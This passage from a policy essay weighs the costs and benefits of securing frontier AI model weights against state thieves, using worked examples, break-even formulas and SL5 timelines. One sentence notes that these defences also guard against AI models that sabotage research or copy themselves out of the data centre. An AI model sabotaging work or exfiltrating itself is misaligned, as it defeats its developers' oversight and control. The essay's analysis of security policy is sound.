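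How much the remaining prize is worth depends on the thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can be used at once, while a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Suppose a developer trains a model in four months using methods a year ahead of its rival's. With its older methods, the rival needs three times as much computing power to train an equal model. If training time depends only on computing power, and a stolen model takes a month to set up, the rival needs:

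| Rival's computing power, compared with the developer's | With its own methods | With stolen methods | With stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| Half | 24 months | 8 months | 1 month |
| A fifth | 60 months | 20 months | 1 month |

The longest times overstate how long a rival would take, because it would improve its own methods and buy more chips in the meantime. The difference between the last two columns is more informative. If a rival has as many chips as the developer, stealing the methods is nearly as good as stealing the weights, so guarding only the weights delays it by three months. The delay is 19 months if the rival has a fifth of the chips.

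The table covers only one model, so it understates what methods are worth over several years. A stolen model becomes outdated, but a good method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. RAND's example is training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which made language models much more useful. A thief who stole that technique before it was published could have applied it to each new model. Other methods lose their value within weeks because someone else discovers them.

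Protecting weights also helps protect methods. RAND says a developer needs an appropriate level of weight security before it adds measures to protect its insights, partly because stolen weights can reveal how the developer built the model. Weak protection for either is therefore a reason to guard both, although a developer that secures only its weights is protected mainly against rivals that are short of chips.

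### A thief who is short of chips

Those same rivals might seem the least worrying because, with few chips, they can't offer a stolen model to millions of users, run thousands of copies of it as researchers, or quickly train a successor. If their theft would do little harm, delaying it would have little benefit.

China's chip shortage worsened in November 2026. A new American rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s. Computing abroad had been important to Chinese developers. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access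 to Nvidia chips abroad, though it is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

Running one copy of a large model takes far fewer chips than training it. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes a price of $4 million to $6 million for one rack of the Nvidia equipment that runs K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, well. A private user could hardly afford the rack, but an intelligence agency could, since it costs about as much as a broker offers for one exploit that takes over an iPhone without any action by the owner. Each rack holds 72 chips, so 330 B200s would fill four and a half racks. A spy agency wouldn't put a stolen model in a rented foreign data centre, but the comparison shows that a restriction tight enough to disrupt training can still leave enough chips to run several copies.

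By contrast, a thousand GPU-years of training would occupy 750 chips for 16 months, and GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years in 2022. GPT-4 was trained on older, slower chips, but later frontier models have needed much more computing power.

Targeted hacking is the clearest use for a small number of copies of a stolen model. An attacker needs one way into one network, while defenders have to check all the software they depend on. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each. A stolen frontier model would cost more per attempt, but an agency that picked a few dozen targets wouldn't need a large data centre. Nor would it need one to analyse stolen documents or get help with a weapon design, because the quality of a few answers matters more there than the number of people served.

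A thief can also make scarce chips go further by distilling the stolen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation attracts Chinese developers with limited computing power because an expensive model only has to answer a hard question once for a cheaper one to learn from the answer. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the cheaper model that read the written lessons cost 5.7 to 8.3 times less to run per task than its teacher from the same family. A thief who has the weights could produce such answers and lessons without hiding from anyone.

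So a chip shortage makes theft less useful for some purposes and more useful for others. Suppose a rival would match a model four months after its completion, but a shortage delays that to ten months and leaves the rival with a tenth of the chips for running models. If it steals the model one month after completion and takes another month to set it up, it now has the model eight months early instead of two. For a public service, eight months at a tenth of the scale is worth 0.8 months at full scale, so the theft does less harm than it would without the shortage. For a hacking unit that needs only one rack, the gain is four times as large.

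The chip shortage also gives the rival a stronger motive to steal the weights, because they contain the result of training that it can't easily repeat. Chip restrictions probably limit what a thief can do on a large scale, but they also make it more important to protect the weights while the restrictions are in force.

### Unix, cryptography and copied music

Alec Muffett, a veteran security engineer, thinks the whole effort is misguided. His *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* responds to RAND's original study. RAND expected protecting frontier models to become more important as the models improved. Muffett expects the opposite, having watched similar controls fail for the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, music and films.

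Muffett discusses only Unix in detail. The American telephone company AT&T owned it, and universities needed the source code for research, so AT&T supplied it under severe legal restrictions. People largely ignored the restrictions and passed copies around. By his account, this lasted from about 1975 until about 1995, when Linux, which anyone could use and change, became a credible replacement. Most commercial versions of Unix then declined. He thinks AI companies will lose in the same way if they rely on secrecy, lawyers and politicians. He thinks they should instead publish their work widely and stay ahead by inventing faster.

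The history of Unix supports part of this argument, since it shows that a competitor that gives its product away can destroy the value of a secret. Chinese open-weight models are putting similar pressure on American companies. Muffett notes that within two years of the first major leak, people were running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers.

But by his dates, AT&T's control lasted about 20 years, and the argument for protecting weights needs only a delay of months. Control ended because of Linux, which its developers wrote independently, and not because of the leaked copies. AT&T lost its lead because a rival caught up, which security can't prevent. Security can only stop a rival from catching up sooner by theft. Unix was also much harder to guard than a closed model, because AT&T had to give the source code to every university that needed it, while a closed model's customers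 never receive its weights.

Cryptography and copied media are better analogies for other parts of the problem. An expert can write down an encryption method in a few pages, so it is more like an algorithmic insight than a file of weights. Any of the millions of people who buy a song can copy it, so a song resembles the early LLaMA model that Meta sent to outside researchers. Timing matters even for media, because a film that leaks a month after its premiere has already sold most of its cinema tickets.

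Muffett's argument is stronger about the long run. If open models stay close to the frontier, protecting an old model becomes pointless. This is a reason to limit how long each model is protected, but it doesn't settle whether protecting it for that long is worth the effort.

### When the weights are what a rival lacks

Lack of the weights is the binding constraint on a rival if getting them would let it do something it otherwise couldn't do for months. Whether getting them would do so depends on what the rival already has and what it wants the model for.

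| Rival | What holds it back | What stolen weights would add |
|---|---|---|
| A spy agency that wants an unreleased hacking model | It has no other way to use the model | The ability itself, for the cost of a few racks |
| A capable AI company with too few chips for training | The time and computing power that training takes | A finished model, which can also teach its own models without restriction |
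| An AI company with plenty of chips, three months behind | A little more development time | A head start of one month at most, if it steals the model at one month old |
| A government that wants a public AI service but has few chips | The computing power to serve users | Little, until it gets more chips |
| A company that wants one narrow skill from a released model | Access to enough good answers | Little more than distillation would give it |

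Delay is most valuable against the first two rivals. It would become valuable against the third if the stolen model could greatly speed up research. The fourth might still use a few copies for spying, so the same government can belong in two rows.

By the time Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, keeping American weights from the company for another month or two would have made little difference. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. As far as anyone has shown, Moonshot reached that level without stealing weights. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 suggested Chinese developers might be very good at building models and not just at distilling American ones.

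By late November Moonshot faced both tighter safeguards against distillation and the possible loss of its foreign chips, which could delay Kimi K4 until the middle of 2027. A stolen American model would have helped with both. But stolen weights may not stay this useful. Z.ai has begun using a data centre with Chinese chips, and on 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-weight model that it says performs as well as models three or four times that size. If that is right, better methods can replace some of the missing chips, and a capable rival will again have less need for stolen weights.

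## What does delay cost the defender, and when is it worth paying?

A rival that is short of chips would gain a lot from stolen weights, so delaying the theft has some value. But security measures also slow the developer's own researchers, and a month of lost research shortens the developer's lead as much as a theft that lets the rival catch up by a month.

### How security slows research

The simplest precaution is to give fewer people access to the weights. Dean assumed that at the end of 2024, about 1,000 people at a leading American developer could interact with model weights in their daily research. He expected that until 2026, such companies would gain more from this broad access than from restricting it. If a developer cut the number to 50, the other 950 would have to use an interface that allows only certain operations, or ask one of the 50 for help.

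The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would change a researcher's working day much more. It keeps the most valuable weights in weight enclaves, groups of machines isolated within an already isolated network. The enclaves run only code that the developer has tested and digitally signed, so nobody can type a command there and see the result immediately. A researcher who wants to examine the numbers inside a model has to write the program elsewhere, submit it and wait for approval. If approval took two hours, someone who used to correct and rerun a program a dozen times a day could do so only four times. The draft reduces this disruption by allowing quick, unreviewed experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves.

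Other rules take up time in smaller ways. At least two vetted people must be present in any room with access to the protected network, so a technician who used to replace a faulty part alone now takes up a colleague's time too. Everyone without the highest clearance needs an escort, and phones, cameras and video calls are banned in these rooms. New training data has to wait in a separate area for screening, and people have to review what the screening software flags.

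The location rule may burden developers the most. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives. A developer that spreads one training run over several data centres might have to stop, or redesign the run so that the sites exchange results perhaps once a day.

If a company divides its staff into compartments, so that each team knows only its own part of the work, fewer people see each problem and can suggest an answer. In *Security*, a talk that predates the draft, Lisa Thiergart (2025) said that the extreme compartments typical of American government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She added that government clearances take too long, that many technical staff are not US citizens, and that engineers don't want to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft's private vetting scheme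 and secure offices in cities such as San Francisco are meant to avoid some of these problems.

We can still only guess how much all this adds up to. OpenAI said in August 2026 that meeting its new standards for isolating models had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It had to check each workload separately before restarting it, and many were still paused. Much of this came from the one-time move to a new system, so it doesn't show how much slower the work will be afterwards.

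Anthropic set out to measure the lasting effect of extreme security on productivity. *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, describes a February 2026 plan to do this in a small "mock secure research environment". Anthropic had built prototypes by October, but its roadmap gives no productivity figures from them. Such figures would probably understate the loss anyway, because the prototypes largely left out physical security.

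### Brundage's case for guarding the weights

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage takes these costs seriously but still thinks strong security is possible. Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote the essay soon after GPT-4.5's release in early 2025. He uses "security doomers" to mean people who think that top state hackers will always get through, or that stopping them would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

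He conceded that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so one that slowed its research or products by 50% would lose its place. So would one whose security annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor. He called either outcome "simply untenable" for the company. The 50% was only an example, and he thought most individual measures would slow a company far less. But adopting them all at once would be very disruptive, so companies tighten security gradually, which he expected to be too slow to protect the very powerful systems he thought were coming soon.

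Some measures could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. Brundage gives the example of requiring a security clearance for everyone at a frontier developer, which would exclude the many foreign staff American companies depend on.

He suggests protecting fewer things more thoroughly. He thinks guarding most of a company's methods would cost too much, since employees carry them in their heads. The weights are easier to protect because the file is so large and so few people need direct access to it. A developer could limit the data centre to a few narrow channels in and out. These would carry only approved kinds of questions and answers, up to a daily limit, and several people would have to agree before the weights could leave.

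Brundage offers two precedents for protecting something that also has to be usable. States have mostly kept nuclear weapons from thieves, even though the weapons have to be ready at all times. The private keys that secure online commerce would be worth billions to a criminal, and their owners routinely keep them safe. The keys are the closer comparison because they are in regular use, but model weights are harder to protect. A key fits inside a small device that does one job and never reveals the key, whereas a frontier model runs across many chips and its developer keeps changing the software around it.

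Brundage aims to make stealing a model much more expensive than building an equivalent one. This gets harder as models get more expensive. He mentions that Stuxnet, the computer attack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and that training runs would soon cost more. If a model costs $5 billion to build, a thief could spend five times what Stuxnet reportedly cost and still break even. This approach works best against a rival with enough chips to build the model itself.

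Brundage also wants governments and philanthropists to fund better confidential computing and free, well-documented designs for secure interfaces, so that companies don't each have to pay for everything. Security tools can become cheaper and easier with practice. His example is single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many programs and is safer and more convenient than separate passwords.

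### A break-even test

A developer can compare the progress it loses to security with the lead it expects security to preserve. Suppose security slows its research by 5%, a loss of 0.6 months of progress over a year. Suppose it also cuts the chance that a rival steals its model that year from 60% to 25%, and that a theft would shorten its lead by three months. Security then preserves an expected 0.35 × 3, or 1.05, months of lead, for a net gain of almost half a month.

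If a theft would shorten the lead by only 1.5 months, the expected saving is 0.53 months. That is less than the 0.6 months spent on security, so the security isn't worth it on this measure alone.

In general, security passes the test if

(p₀ − p₁) × G > 12 × s

Here p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of theft without and with the security, s is the slowdown, and G is the months of lead the defender would lose in a theft. G equals the thief's gain from the earlier formula, which depends on the rival's lag and the model's age. The table gives the largest slowdown worth accepting.

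| Lead lost in a theft | Chance of theft falls by 10 points | Falls by 35 points | Falls by 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.3% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| 3 months | 2.5% | 8.8% | 15% |
| 6 months | 5% | 17.5% | 30% |
| 12 months | 10% | 35% | 60% |

Most 2026 models belong in the first three rows. The last row applies to a model that greatly speeds up research, like the one in the LessWrong example, where the leading country lost 12 months because of the theft.

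Brundage's 50% slowdown would set the defender back six months a year. Even if it prevented a theft that was otherwise certain, it would be worthwhile only if that theft would have cut the defender's lead by more than six months. He is therefore right to rule it out for nearly every model of 2026, though perhaps not for a model that could automate research.

The test also works for defences that only delay the theft. If the chance of theft stays at 60% but the thief gets the model a month later, the developer saves 0.6 months of lead on average, the same amount it would lose from a 5% slowdown. A limit on outgoing data that added four months to the copying would justify a slowdown of up to 20%, provided the thief would otherwise have gained at least four months.

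A developer should test each measure separately, because a combination can pass even when one of its measures loses more time than it saves. Suppose a set of small changes slows work by 1% and cuts the chance of theft from 60% to 35%. An isolated network then slows work by another 4% and cuts the chance from 35% to 25%. With three months of lead at stake, the small changes lose 0.12 months of work over a year and save an expected 0.75 months of lead. The network loses 0.48 months and saves 0.3. Together they pass the test, but the developer would do better with the small changes alone.

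These examples depend on probabilities that nobody can measure well. If the security in the first example cut the chance of theft only to 40%, it would just break even. Dean's definition of a security level allows roughly a 25% chance of theft a year, so getting the risk that low against a state's top-priority operation would require SL5, which a company probably couldn't reach with only a 5% slowdown. At anything above 8.8%, the three-month example fails too.

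### What the test leaves out

The test counts only lost lead, but a thief can also use a stolen model to hack, spy or help build weapons. Including this misuse can easily change the answer. With 1.5 months of lead at stake, the security falls short by about two days. If preventing the misuse that would follow a theft were worth even one week of lead, the security would be worthwhile.

Thiergart and colleagues point out that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the data centre. A developer that already has to isolate its models to guard against such behaviour, as OpenAI did in 2026, also gets some protection against thieves without slowing down any further.

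Whether the security is worth it also depends on whose losses count. Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that a company bears only a fraction of the harm when someone breaks into its AI systems. For example, if a foreign state planted a hidden weakness to exploit in a war, the company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. Suppose a company bears a third of the loss from a theft. In the three-month example, the security would be worth 0.35 months to the company, so it wouldn't give up 0.6 months for it, even though the country as a whole would benefit.

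Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, also describes a race to the bottom in which a company that invests heavily in security loses ground to competitors that don't. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 would not keep out criminal syndicates or insiders.

One company's security may also do little for its country if another company is almost as advanced and poorly protected. Suppose the second company is a month behind the leader. A thief who fails at the leader can steal the second company's model instead, so each theft the leader prevents then saves the country only one month. The expected saving drops from 1.05 months to 0.35, which no longer covers the cost. If both companies adopt the same measures, the country gets the full benefit and neither company falls behind the other. This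 is a good argument for a common requirement, set by law or by agreement.

### Delay until prevention is ready

A defender could also use delay temporarily, to protect the weights until much stronger defences are ready. Three proposals give an idea of how long that might take.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first version of their standard concentrates on work that has to start years ahead. It requires buildings to meet many of the US government rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets, including shielding against stray radio signals. It also requires AI chips to protect the weights even if a hacker controls the rest of the computer or someone physically attacks the chip. Current chips fall short, and chip makers need years to change a design, so developers have to ask for the changes early. The draft lets a company's own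 security chief certify its buildings, though the task force isn't sure how much assurance that gives.

Nevo proposes a national effort lasting two to three years, led from the White House. The government would begin with small, secure sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that turned out to be critical only after training. Full-scale secure data centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help run them. Every three months, American intelligence agencies would test important AI systems by attacking them with zero-days, break-ins and other methods that a hired red team can't use.

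AI 2027 gives a shorter estimate, from Dean, of about 12 months to move from SL3 to SL5. If the yearly chances in the break-even test apply, a developer with weak defences would have a 60% chance of losing its weights before finishing the work. Better temporary defences would cut that to 25%.

Both Nevo and the SL5 task force want to give developers the option of strong security without making them use it yet. Building that option costs money, but as Nevo says, having the tools ready doesn't in itself slow down AI. Research slows only once a developer starts using them. If SL5 slowed work by 30%, a developer would lose 3.6 months of progress by using it all year, but 0.9 months by using it only for the three most sensitive months.

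But switching it on takes time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a goal of three to six months. A developer that waited until it had a dangerous model could lose the model in the meantime, or find that an intruder was already inside. So the developer would have to decide before training finished.

SL5 security may also arrive after it is needed. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the current path, SL5 will probably come after AI can automate AI research. For at least a year, then, developers may have models well worth protecting at SL5 but defences that can only delay a state.

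Strong security might become less of a burden in that period. Dean expects automation to let a leading company cut the number of people with access to its newest methods from about 2,000 to 200 during 2027, and then to about 100. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to get more of a model's value from their own research and less from customers, and a model without customers is much easier to isolate.

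Some measures that delay theft also help prevent it. The SL5 draft keeps a hardware limit on outgoing data in case everything else fails, and a developer can install a looser version now. Requiring several people to approve access to the weights also serves both purposes. But quick improvements can hold up the larger project. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its mock secure environment from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on general hardening, which it judged would do more for safety in the short run. It did finish the phase, so in this case the quick improvements delayed the work on isolation by four and a half months but didn't replace it.

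### Settling for too little, or demanding too much

Accepting delay as a goal could give developers an excuse for weak security. Almost any defence delays a thief a little, so a company that promises only delay can't really fail. Lampson (2004), in *Computer Security in the Real World*, blamed the poor security of most computers on a similar tendency to do the minimum. Security is expensive and a nuisance, so people learn from experience how little they can get away with, and those who have seen little damage decide they don't need much. AI developers are in that position, because nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights by a state.

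Anthropic's safety policy gives some support to this worry. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations alone, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It promises to follow them only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

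Anthropic has a point, since the example of the poorly protected second company shows that one careful developer can't secure a whole country's lead. The reasoning is weaker for a company whose model is well ahead of the others, because a thief has no good substitute to steal. It would also be easy for every developer to wait for the others to improve their security first.

The opposite worry is that people who insist on perfect security will end up with none. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticised this attitude in *A case against security nihilism* (2021), after reports about NSO, an Israeli company that sells phone-hacking tools to governments. He accepted that Apple couldn't prevent every zero-day attack, but thought it could make NSO's job much harder (9to5Mac, 2021). NSO could afford to attack so many phones because it rarely lost an exploit and could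 replace those it lost. If Apple and Google raised the cost of attacks and the risk of getting caught, NSO would have to be more selective.

Green's argument applies only partly here, because a state that wants one model may simply pay the extra expense, though it can't avoid the extra time as easily. Thiergart similarly argued that trying is worthwhile even if SL5 proves out of reach, since developers could still make attacks "a lot more expensive".

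A developer can aim for delay without lowering its standards if it says which attacker its defences should hold off, for how long and with what probability. Outsiders could then judge whether it was doing enough, and the developer could raise the target as better chips and buildings became available. Anthropic's roadmap sets a deadline of July 2027 for most of its planned improvements, but no target for how many months they should delay a theft.
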